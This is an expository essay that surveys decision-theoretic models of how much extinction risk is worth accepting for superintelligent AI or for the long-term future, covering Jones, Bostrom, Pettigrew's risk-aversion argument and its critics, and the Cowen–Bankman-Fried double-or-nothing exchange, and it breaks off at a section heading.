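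With logarithmic utility (γ = 1) or any lower γ, infinite consumption has infinite utility, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above one. This result is a reason to want utility to have an upper limit, but an upper limit doesn't guarantee caution. Utility has one at γ = 1.2, and his formula still gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 38% in exchange for infinite consumption. The acceptable risk is low only if utility levels off not far above today's American standard of living.

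The thresholds also depend on valuing a year of life at six years' consumption. If it were worth only three, the threshold for infinite consumption at γ = 2 would rise from 7% to 12.5%.

### Longer lives

Halving mortality raises the extinction risk that the model accepts at γ = 3 from about 2% to more than 25%, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones describes these extra years as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

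The 25% threshold follows from the discount and mortality rates. Jones's planner discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births, and another 1% of people die each year, so each year counts 2% less than the one before. A constant stream of good years is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. If mortality falls to 0.5%, the combined rate is 1.5% and the stream is worth about 67 years. The planner would therefore accept a risk of everyone's death of up to 1 − 50/67, or 25%, even if nobody became any richer.

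Giving more weight to the future can therefore raise or lower the threshold. Jones lowers the 1% rate to −0.45%, meaning that births more than offset the planner's impatience. If the AI brings infinite consumption but leaves mortality unchanged, the threshold at γ = 2 falls from 7% to 3%, because society would be risking a longer future in which people would have become rich anyway. If the AI also halves mortality, the threshold rises from 30% to 91%, because the weight on the future then falls by only 0.05% a year instead of 0.55%, which makes the future worth eleven times as much.

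The 91% depends on population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed while people live longer. In his simpler case, without growth or discounting, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. A planner who adds up everyone's years of life should then accept a risk of up to 50%. The population also doubles, so someone who doubts that more people make the world better has less reason to accept so much risk.

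### A gamble for people already alive

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves future people out altogether. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching this AI kills everyone with probability *x*, the launch raises life expectancy when

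(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

Bostrom also gives a general formula. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after, then launching is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

The threshold is as high as 97% mostly because the model assumes that lives become 35 times as long. If people gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, the threshold would be 67%.

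Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. A roulette player can put the gun down and be safe, but everyone alive will die within decades if nothing changes. The surgery comparison suits a person who wants to live longer, but it fits humanity less well because the species can outlive its present members.

Discounting greatly reduces the threshold. At Bostrom's middle rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 more years is worth about 18 years today, and one of 1,400 more years is worth only about 33. The table applies his assumptions one after another to the choice between launching now and never launching.

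| Assumptions | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% |
| with a 3% discount rate | 44% |
| and life after the launch twice as good | 72% |
| and a curved value of life-years (γ = 0.26) | 61% |

Most people would not stake their remaining years on a coin toss that might double them, and the last row reflects this. Bostrom takes 0.26 as a typical gamma from health economists' research on how fast extra life-years lose value. At this value, doubling one's remaining years justifies a risk of death of at most 40%, which is below the coin toss's 50%.

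Jones's gamma measures how fast extra consumption loses value within a year of life, while Bostrom's measures how fast extra years lose value, so the two are not comparable. Someone could consistently have a gamma of 2 for consumption and 0.26 for years. If the gamma for years were one or more, immediate death would have a utility of minus infinity on Bostrom's curve, and no risk of it would be acceptable.

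The threshold also varies from person to person. If success adds 20 years to every life, someone with five years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, while a child with 75 years left should accept only up to 21%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worse off would probably make the best launch date earlier.

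### If the launch can wait

The 97% applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If research makes the AI safer over time, launching now must also be better than launching later.

Without discounting or curvature, the cost of waiting is easy to work out. If the risk at launch is *p*, launching now gives each person an average of 1,400 × (1 − *p*) more years. A year's delay brings a 2.5% chance of dying first, which costs 35 × (1 − *p*) of those years, although people live about one year in the meantime. If safety research reduces *p* at a rate *r* per year, the delay saves 1,400 × *r* × *p* years. The cost and the saving are equal when

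*p* = 34 ÷ (35 + 1,400*r*).

People should wait until the risk falls to this level, then launch. The table shows the level for several rates of progress, and how long they should wait if the risk starts at 50%.

| Fall in the risk each year | Launch when the risk is | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
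| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Delays are longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because very slow progress isn't worth waiting for and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Someone who would accept a 97% risk of everyone's death rather than give up the AI for ever should still wait rather than accept a 20% risk if research is cutting the risk by a tenth each year.

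In this model, people who repeat the calculation every year won't put off the launch forever, because the risk level at which they should launch stays the same while the actual risk keeps falling towards it. Bostrom warns that real decision-makers might still procrastinate, for instance if those in charge are always fairly young and healthy.

Discounting usually favours a later launch, since it reduces the value of the distant centuries that success would bring. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, a higher discount rate can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

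Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work to less careful developers or turning into a permanent ban.

Houlden examines a six-month pause in a version of Jones's model where AI brings 30% growth. The pause lowers the annual risk of extinction from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases, the pause isn't worth the delay. It helps only when utility is not very curved and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause makes the future about 3% more valuable.

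### Objections to the 97% figure

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's case for haste abhorrent. He first objects that it counts only people now alive, a surprising restriction from a philosopher known for stressing the value of future generations. Bostrom says he is leaving the impersonal view for later work. Häggström answers that Bostrom is still responsible for which question he studies first, because an AI disaster may come before the later work does.

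Governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live centuries from now. One can cite this to defend counting only present people, but it supports giving future people less weight, which is very different from giving them none. A voter who would not pay much to benefit people in the thirtieth century may still care a great deal whether anyone is alive then.

Häggström's second objection is that the calculation is based on people's well-being and mostly leaves out what they want. He thinks the average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess about other people, but if he is right, the diminishing value of extra life-years cannot explain the refusal. To reject a 1% risk for a life 35 times as long, someone would need a gamma of about 0.997, while the estimates that Bostrom cites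 lie between 0.15 and 0.35. People who refuse would have to care about something besides the length and quality of their own life, such as their children's future or the survival of humanity, or doubt that they would get the longer life.

Bostrom considers people's concern for one another, but only for those already alive. He argues that grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents, so the effects roughly cancel. Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions the consent of those at risk. Lack of consent is a separate reason to refuse a gamble.

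Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk of extinction can be read as the expected fraction of people who die. The calculation then rates a launch with a 97% risk of extinction the same as a launch that is certain to kill a random 97% of people and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second launch horrifying. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think it better than the first, because 240 million survivors could carry on.

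Bostrom replies that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. He adds that the lottery leaves survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives, which some people mind even when everyone had the same chance. This second reply resembles Fleurbaey's rule in the previous section, which favours a shared fate. But equality would have to matter more than the whole future of humanity to justify the gamble. Jones acknowledges a similar gap in his own model, where a 10% risk of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He says treating extinction as worse could lower his thresholds.

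The 97% is the level of risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy. Bostrom also denies that it is an acceptable level of risk, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. That is a fair description of the formula, although his own table of thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He adds discounting, curvature in the utility function and the option to wait because the simple version leaves out so much.

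The simple version also makes assumptions about the outcomes that critics can dispute:

- *Failure is no worse than death.* If a badly designed AI kept people alive in misery, and this were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the threshold would be 1,360 ÷ 2,800, or 49%.
- *Everyone gets the longer life.* If only 3% of people did and the rest kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 81 years, and the threshold would be about 50%. Those who were sure to be left out should accept no risk at all.
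- *Nothing else will extend life.* If ordinary medicine was going to give people 200 more years anyway, the threshold would fall only to 86%, but waiting would become much cheaper. Bostrom imagines a 90% fall in age-related mortality within five years. A 50-year delay would then cost people about as much risk of death as a delay of less than ten years does now.

### Selfish, altruistic and long-term choosers

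If everyone has the same prospects and all live or die together, a selfish chooser and an altruist who counts only existing people accept the same maximum risk of everyone's death. In Bostrom's example, the selfish chooser weighs 1,400 years of life with the launch against 40 without it. The altruist multiplies both figures by 8 billion, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

Selfish and altruistic choosers disagree when the chooser's prospects differ from everyone else's. Suppose only the chooser would get the 1,400 years and everyone else would keep their 40. A selfish chooser should still accept a 97% risk, but an altruist should accept almost no risk, because one person's gain is tiny beside the lives of 8 billion people. A developer who expects extra profit or fame from success is in a milder version of this position.

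Counting future people makes a much larger difference. The table adds the future 70-year lives from the earlier example and assumes that these people will exist if humanity survives, whether or not anyone launches the AI. The last column also assumes a 20% chance that something else soon kills everyone if no one launches it.

| Future lives counted | Threshold if refusing is safe | Threshold if refusing carries a 20% extinction risk |
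|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% |
| 1 trillion | 13% | 31% |
| 100 trillion | 0.16% | 20.1% |

As the assumed size of the future grows, the benefit to people now alive matters less, and the highest acceptable extinction risk from launching falls towards the extinction risk from refusing. Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future should launch only if that makes extinction less likely.

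This result depends on assuming that the AI would leave later generations no better off. If it also made each of their lives 35 times as long, the threshold would return to 97%. But later generations could gain most of that benefit from a later launch too, so the long-term view still favours patience. As Bostrom notes, his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best on the impersonal view if they reduce the risk of extinction.

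He also cites a 2021 model by Binder that makes the disagreement about timing precise. Humanity faces a constant background risk of extinction, at a rate *h* per year, until it launches a superintelligence that removes it. The launch has its own risk, which falls at a rate *r* as people wait. To give humanity the best chance of survival, they should launch when that risk has fallen to

*h* ÷ (*h* + *r*).

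If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the risk from launching the AI falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1%. But a selfish person with 40 years left also has a 2.5% chance each year of dying from ordinary causes, so their total yearly risk, *h*, is 2.6%, and they should launch at 21%. A government that cares only about its own survival, and thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, should launch at 9%. All of them want to survive and agree about how dangerous the AI is, but they face different risks while they wait.

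### What children change

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) study how the risks of one's own death and of everyone's death affect the weight people give to the future. In their model, each person has a constant chance *m* of dying in any year, and humanity has a constant chance *M* of becoming extinct. A purely selfish person multiplies the value of each later year by a further (1 − *m*) × (1 − *M*), because either event would end their life and they don't care which one does.

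The head of a family who cares equally about every generation can treat the two risks differently, because births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. If births exactly replace deaths, someone in the family will be there to enjoy the future as long as humanity survives, so the factor is 1 − *M*. Growiec and Prettner also consider the evolutionary perspective of a gene. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so one birth for each death offsets only part of the loss.

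Growiec and Prettner derive discount factors, from which we can calculate acceptance thresholds. Suppose that *m* is 2%, *M* is 0.1%, and an AI could halve *m*. For the selfish person, this raises the future's value from about 48 years to about 91, so they should accept an extinction risk of up to 48%. For a family that stays the same size, halving the death rate does not change the future's value, so its head should accept no risk. Few people think a birth fully makes up for their own death, so most parents' thresholds would presumably fall between these two limits.

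The paradox in the title is that a greater danger of extinction can weaken the motive to prevent it, because people who expect the world to end soon have less reason to invest in the future. If the family learns that the annual extinction risk is 1.1% instead of 0.1%, the value it places on the future falls from 1,000 years to about 91. For the selfish person, the value falls much less, from 48 years to about 32.

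Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, when people believe that a particular measure would reduce the risk. Its effect depends on the size of the reduction. For the family, permanently cutting an annual risk of 1% to 0.9% adds about 11 years to the value of the future, but cutting 10% to 9.9% adds only about a tenth of a year. Cutting 10% to 1% would add 90 years, so a high risk of extinction discourages small improvements far more than large ones.

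## Does aversion to risk count against extinction or in favour of it?

In the previous section's models, a chooser can be cautious only by having a curved utility function. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility also lets the chooser give extra weight to worse outcomes. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, this makes people less willing to risk it. But if a long and miserable future is also possible, the same caution can favour extinction.

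### Two ways to be cautious

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a birdwatcher called Sheila who is choosing between two nature reserves. At one she is sure to see 49 new species, and at the other she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new species gives her as much pleasure as the last, so according to expected utility theory she should gamble, because the expected number of new species is 50. Yet it seems reasonable for her to take the sure 49, and the reason can't be that extra species are worth less to her.

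Buchak's rule builds up the value of a gamble from its worst outcome:

1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on.
2. Start with *u*₁, because the chooser is certain to get at least that.
3. For each step up, take the gain over the outcome just below and multiply it by *r*(*P*), where *P* is the probability of doing at least that well.
4. Add everything together.

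In symbols,

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

The risk function *r* rises continuously from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the rule is the same as expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a half chance of a gain counts as only a quarter, so Sheila values the risky reserve at 25 birds. The worse outcome of a coin toss then has three times the weight of the better one. According to Mogensen (2024), *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Buchak thinks a ratio of five to one is close to the limit of what is reasonable.

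A curved utility function could also explain Sheila's choice, but some choices don't fit any utility curve. In a case from the economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
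| D | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer B to A and also prefer C to D. Tickets 1–89 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so under expected utility they don't affect either comparison. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers B to A must therefore prefer D to C, whatever the shape of their utility curve.

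Buchak's rule allows both preferences. Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², A is worth 0.99 and B is worth 1, while C is worth 0.020 and D only 0.012.

### When extinction is the worst outcome, and when it is not

Suppose humanity can have a future worth 12 for certain, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of a future worth 14 and a 10% chance of extinction, worth 0. The gamble has an expected utility of 12.6, so expected utility theory favours it. A cautious chooser with *r*(*p*) = *p*² values the gamble at only 0.81 × 14, or 11.34, and so declines it.

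Squaring the probabilities lowers the highest acceptable risk of extinction from 1 − *s*/*u* to 1 − √(*s*/*u*), where *s* is the value of refusing the gamble and *u* the value of winning it. This limit falls from 50% to 29% if winning would be twice as good as refusing, and from 97% to 83% if it would be 35 times as good, as in Bostrom's simplest case.

Now suppose survival itself is the gamble. It has a 60% chance of leading to a good future worth +10, a 10% chance of ending in extinction anyway, and a 30% chance of leading to a miserable future worth −10. The alternative is certain extinction, worth 0. Survival has an expected utility of 6 − 3 = 3, so expected utility theory favours it. The risk-weighted value is

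−10 + 0.7² × 10 + 0.6² × 10 = −10 + 4.9 + 3.6 = −1.5.

The same cautious chooser now prefers extinction. The calculation starts from the miserable future, and extinction is a step up from it.

However, caution doesn't always favour extinction when misery is possible. If survival can lead only to +10 or −10, the chooser who squares probabilities prefers survival when the chance of misery is below 29%. Under expected utility theory, the limit is 50%.

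### Pettigrew's argument

Pettigrew argues that aversion to risk can count in favour of extinction even when a miserable future is extremely unlikely. His target is longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to ensure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives in it. He measures the value of each possible future in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

| Future | Value | Present probability |
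|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

The two extreme futures each contain ten billion people for a billion years. A donor can support a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or a Quiet End Foundation, which peacefully raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion.

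Under expected utility, a donation to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion happy years, whereas saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about seven thousand ordinary ones. With the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, the donation makes things worse, and the Quiet End Foundation becomes the best choice. This function is only moderately cautious, since a birdwatcher who used it would prefer seeing 36 new species for certain to an even chance of seeing 100.

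The next table shows what causes the reversal. It gives the effect of a donation to the Happy Future Fund in millions of happy years, and adds a third risk function for comparison.

| Effect of the donation | *r* = *p* | *r* = *p*^1.5 | *r* = (*p* + *p*²)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy future more likely | +1,010 | +4.8 | +505 |
| Mediocre future more likely | +1 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Long miserable future more likely | −10 | −15 | −15 |
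| Total | +1,001 | −9 | +491 |

Raising probabilities to the power of 1.5 increases the weight of the miserable future by only 50%. It affects the happy future much more, because a probability of 1 in 100,000 now counts as about 1 in 32 million.

The function in the last column is almost as cautious about coin tosses (a birdwatcher who used it would settle for 38 species), and it gives the miserable future the same extra weight. But it always gives a small chance of something wonderful a weight of at least half its probability, so it still strongly favours the Happy Future Fund. The argument therefore depends less on caution about terrible outcomes than on nearly ignoring small chances of very good ones. Pettigrew varies the probabilities and utilities in his tests but uses only power functions.

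Within that family, the result holds for any initial probability of extinction, including Toby Ord's estimate of one in six. Counting animals may strengthen it, since the number of farm animals has risen enormously while their lives have become worse. The result is easier to overturn if art and science make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. At a power of 1.5, tripling the value of the happy future reverses the ranking, but at 1.6 even multiplying it by eight does not.

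Someone who agrees with Frick that humanity has value in itself could add that value to both long futures, and doing so might also reverse the ranking. Pettigrew replies that humanity matters because of what people can do, such as loving one another and creating art, and that people in the miserable future never do these things.

### Choosing for people with different attitudes to risk

So far, the argument applies only to donors who are cautious. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with a mountaineering example. A leader must decide whether to take seven companions up a treacherous slope, where her fall would drag down and badly injure the whole group. All eight agree about the probabilities and how good or bad each outcome would be, but five would continue and three, who are more cautious, would turn back. The leader has no time to consult them, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

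Buchak's principle for such decisions is to use the other person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude within reason. Buchak, in *Weighing the risks of climate change*, argues on similar grounds that climate policy should give extra weight to the worse possible consequences. Pettigrew finds the principle too strong, because even a one-in-a-million chance that someone is extremely cautious would decide the matter. He proposes a version with three parts:

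- When choosing for one person, combine the attitudes they might have according to how likely each is, but give the more cautious ones extra weight.
- When choosing for a group, combine its members' attitudes, again with extra weight for the more cautious.
- When it is unclear who will be affected, do this for each possible population and then combine the results in the same way.

The principle applies only when somebody could come to harm. For example, a traveller may book a cautious friend a holiday that will be either good or wonderful, even if the friend would have preferred one that was sure to be very good. Most people seem averse to risk, and Pettigrew expects this to remain true. He concludes that even a donor who is not cautious may have to choose cautiously on behalf of future people, and therefore support the Quiet End Foundation.

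In the abstract of the version published in 2024, Pettigrew presents his argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as a recommendation to hasten extinction. He leaves open whether the mistake lies in the longtermist's view of what is good or in judging acts only by their consequences.

### Should other people's caution count?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that we have much reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. If an attitude to risk is only a person's judgment about how to pursue their own goals, it is unclear why anyone else should follow it, except that person's legal proxy or elected representative. A simpler reason for the mountain leader to turn back may be that her companions have not consented to a serious risk of injury. Consent also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a willing patient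 without finding out how cautious the patient is.

They also find it hard to justify giving extra weight to the cautious. Someone who wanted to reach the summit can complain that the leader was too timid, just as a cautious climber can complain that the leader was too bold. Buchak admits that treating these complaints differently looks unprincipled, but defends it by appealing to intuitions about particular cases.

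If attitudes to risk do reflect what is good for people, another difficulty arises. Suppose two people both prefer B to A and C to D in Allais's case. One policy gives B to the first person and C to the second, while another gives A to the first and D to the second. Whichever ticket comes up, the two policies give out the same pair of prizes and differ only in who gets which. An impartial planner who cares about outcomes therefore has no reason to prefer either policy, even though both people prefer the one with B and C.

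Kowalczyk and Venkatesh take this as evidence that people's attitudes to risk do not express their interests. Mogensen draws a different conclusion from almost the same example. Buchak defends her principle on the grounds that we should be able to justify our choices to each person affected. This requirement favours the policy both people want. But consequentialists, who judge acts only by the value of their outcomes, have no reason to prefer that policy. Pettigrew's argument assumes consequentialism, so Mogensen thinks it cannot also rely on Buchak's defence.

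Pettigrew answers in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that we must justify our attitude to risk to the people affected by a choice, but need not justify the choice itself to them. Consequentialism ranks outcomes but doesn't settle how cautious to be in pursuing them, so we can be as cautious as those people are without adopting their goals. Mogensen replies that any duty to match their caution must still come from something other than the value of outcomes, and he seems right. If several attitudes to risk are equally reasonable, a pure consequentialist may use any of them.

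### People who may never exist

Future people raise a further problem because our choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born during the parent's turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A child born in the parent's thirties would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. Whatever the parent does, the child whose attitude to risk counts will favour the other option, because the cautious child would favour waiting and the risk-loving child would favour the gamble.

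We could try to avoid this by judging each option only by the attitudes of the people who would exist if we chose it, but this rule can favour an option whose every outcome is worse. Suppose a parent is choosing between a quiet suburb, where their child would grow up cautious, and a hectic city, where the child would grow up bold. The child will face the same fifty-fifty gamble in either place, but life in the suburb is slightly more pleasant, so each outcome is slightly better there. The rule still favours the city, because the bold child would put a higher value on the gamble.

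Pettigrew can reply that this doesn't matter if every possible future population would be cautious enough to reject the risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think it unlikely that they all would be.

Mogensen finds a deeper problem with respecting everyone's attitude to risk. To do so, we should first work out how good a gamble is for each person by their own standards, and then combine the results. But if someone exists in only some of the outcomes, the gamble as a whole has no defined value for them, because they have no level of well-being, not even zero, in the outcomes where they don't exist. Counting only people who are certain to exist avoids this, but it leaves out almost everyone in the distant future.

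We could also work out each person's value assuming that their population exists, and then apply Buchak's rule to the possible populations. Mogensen shows that this can go wrong, using an example with three equally likely states and *r*(*p*) = *p*². A dash means that the person does not exist.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, without the change | 0 | 0 | – |
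| Csaba, with the change | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only change is that Csaba gets a life worth living in state 3. Without it, the three states contain three different populations, with total well-being of 4, 10 and 10, so the gamble is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or 6.67. With the change, states 2 and 3 contain the same population. Each person in it then faces a gamble between those two states, and risk aversion lowers the value of that gamble, so the total for that population is only 5.25. Adding a good life, which harms nobody, therefore reduces the value of the whole gamble to 4.56.

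Mogensen knows of no rule that respects people's attitudes to risk and also works when the population varies, but he doesn't prove that none exists. His objection applies only to choosing on behalf of others, so it doesn't affect Pettigrew's more limited argument about donors who are themselves cautious.

### Better ways to avoid misery

Even a very cautious donor may have better options than extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that we could work directly against possible causes of a miserable long future, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Moving probability from the miserable future to a better long one is preferable to moving the same amount to extinction, however cautious we are.

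In Pettigrew's model, extinction is also a very inefficient way to prevent misery. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, but lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about 1 in a trillion. A charity that shifted slightly more probability than that directly from the miserable future to the happy one would therefore do more good at any level of caution.

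Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that a peaceful end is possible. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, without a single accident. More realistic methods, such as building weapons for a future war, would cause suffering and might make the worst future more likely.

### Independence and choices made in stages

The standard objection to Buchak's theory is that it violates the independence axiom. Anyone with Allais's preferences violates the axiom, because their choice reverses when the amount that tickets 1–89 pay changes equally for both options.

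This can make people abandon their own plans. Suppose someone with the utilities above prefers B, the sure million, to A, but before choosing they learn that their ticket is not among the first 89. The choice is now between a sure million, worth 1, and a 10/11 chance of five million, worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so they switch to the gamble. To avoid switching, they might refuse the information even if it were free.

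Buchak accepts that her rule violates independence. In her view, a cautious person cares about how the outcomes of a whole gamble are spread, so we can't value it by simply adding up the values of its parts. Mogensen explains that the rule therefore has to apply to final outcomes, not to intermediate events that are still uncertain. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh report that Buchak also defends avoiding free information on the ground that it might be misleading. That argument has some force here, since the news would lead the ticket holder to take a gamble that could leave them with nothing.

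Her defence does not cover another case that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe. Two planets will both become dystopias, worth −100 each, with probability 30%, or both become utopias, worth 100 each, with probability 70%. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², civilisation on a single planet is worth −2, so humanity would rather end it. Humans can end their own civilisation now and leave the other planet alone, which is worth −2. Or they can wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting them prevent civilisation on the other planet too. If it works, the result is worth 0, which is better than −2. But the option of waiting is worth

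−100 + 0.85² × 100 + 0.35² × 100 = −15.5.

An even chance of 0 or the original gamble comes out worse than either alone, because adding a middling outcome reduces the weight of the best outcome more than that of the worst. Waiting only gives humanity a chance to do something it already wants to do, and brings no misleading information.

### If much else is uncertain

Tarsney avoids choosing a risk function by counting one option as rationally better than another only if the first stochastically dominates the second. As explained in the first section, dominance can rank many more gambles when the chooser is very unsure how much value the rest of the world contains.

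Uncertainty about the value of everything else can overturn both cautious verdicts above. Suppose this value is independent of the choice, and its probability falls off exponentially on either side of the best estimate. Once the standard deviation exceeds about 26, the 90% chance of 14 dominates the sure 12. Once it exceeds about 20, survival with a 30% risk of misery dominates certain extinction. A chooser who follows Buchak's rule never prefers a dominated option, so one who squares probabilities should accept the gamble in the first case and choose survival in the second.

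Under the same assumptions, the Happy Future Fund dominates both of Pettigrew's other options if the standard deviation is at least about a third of the value of the long happy future. Somebody who thinks the universe may contain many other civilisations could well be that uncertain, but somebody who counts only human lives probably isn't, because most of their uncertainty is about the future at stake. A normal distribution would not give these results however large its standard deviation, because its tails fall off too fast.

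*Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) calls it absurd to leave two options unranked whenever neither dominates the other, and treats dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. This objection is strongest for someone with little background uncertainty, because Tarsney's theory would give them almost no guidance. But the dominance results don't depend on accepting Tarsney's theory as complete.

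### Caution about making a difference

Some people are averse to risk in the difference they make, but not in how the world turns out. Such a donor may prefer a charity that is certain to do some good to one that will probably achieve nothing, even if the second would do more good on average.

These two kinds of caution can lead to opposite choices about extinction. Suppose survival is worth 1,000, extinction is worth 0, and the risk of extinction is 1%. A donor can either lower that risk to 0.9% or add 1.5 to the value of the world whether or not humanity survives. The table compares the options using *r*(*p*) = *p*² for both kinds of caution.

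| | Lower the extinction risk | Add 1.5 for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 1.5 |
| Caution about outcomes | 1.98 | 1.5 |
| Caution about one's own difference | 0.001 | 1.5 |

A donor who is cautious about outcomes gives extra weight to the worst one, extinction, and so prefers to reduce the risk of it. But a donor who is cautious about how much difference they make strongly prefers the sure gain, because reducing extinction risk has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of achieving anything.

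Hilary Greaves and her co-authors argue that being cautious about the difference one makes conflicts with wanting the world to be better, because it can lead people to choose dominated options. Suppose a coin toss will make the world worth 0 or 10. One donation adds 1 either way, so the final value is 1 or 11. Another adds 12 if the world would have been worth 0 and subtracts 8 if it would have been worth 10, so the final value is 12 or 2. The second donation dominates the first, since an even chance of 2 or 12 is better than an even chance of 1 or 11. But a donor who fears doing harm may still choose the first. If a thousand donors face this choice with separate coins and all choose the first donation, they add 1,000 in total. If they all choose the second, they add about 2,000, with less than a 1% chance of adding under 1,000.

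## What happens when the gamble is repeated or its prize grows without limit?

If a thousand donors each take a favourable gamble with their own coin, they will almost certainly come out ahead in total. But a chooser who stakes everything on each of a thousand such gambles in a row will almost certainly end with nothing, because a single loss ends the series.

### Double or nothing with the Earth

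In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed later that year, about such a series. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Bankman-Fried agrees that he is a fairly pure utilitarian and says he feels very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then asks whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing.

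If each Earth is worth 1, a round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a chooser who maximises expected value will play. After *n* rounds there are either 2^*n* Earths or none, and the expected number is 1.02^*n*.

| Rounds | Earths after a perfect run | Chance that anyone is alive | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 35 | 34 billion | 1 in 17 billion | 2.00 |
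| 100 | about 10^30 | about 1 in 10^29 | 7.2 |

Cowen asked whether this wouldn't "St. Petersburg paradox" everyone into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied: "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." In the St Petersburg game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, even though half of all players win only 2.

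He is right that this might happen after any fixed number of rounds, but if play never stops, its probability is zero. A plan to play forever is therefore worth nothing, and someone who maximises expected value should reject it. But the same person should prefer ten rounds to nine and a hundred to ten, so no number of rounds is best. If they decide before each round whether to play, they will always find the next one favourable, and so will carry out the endless plan that they reject.

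### Refusing the first round

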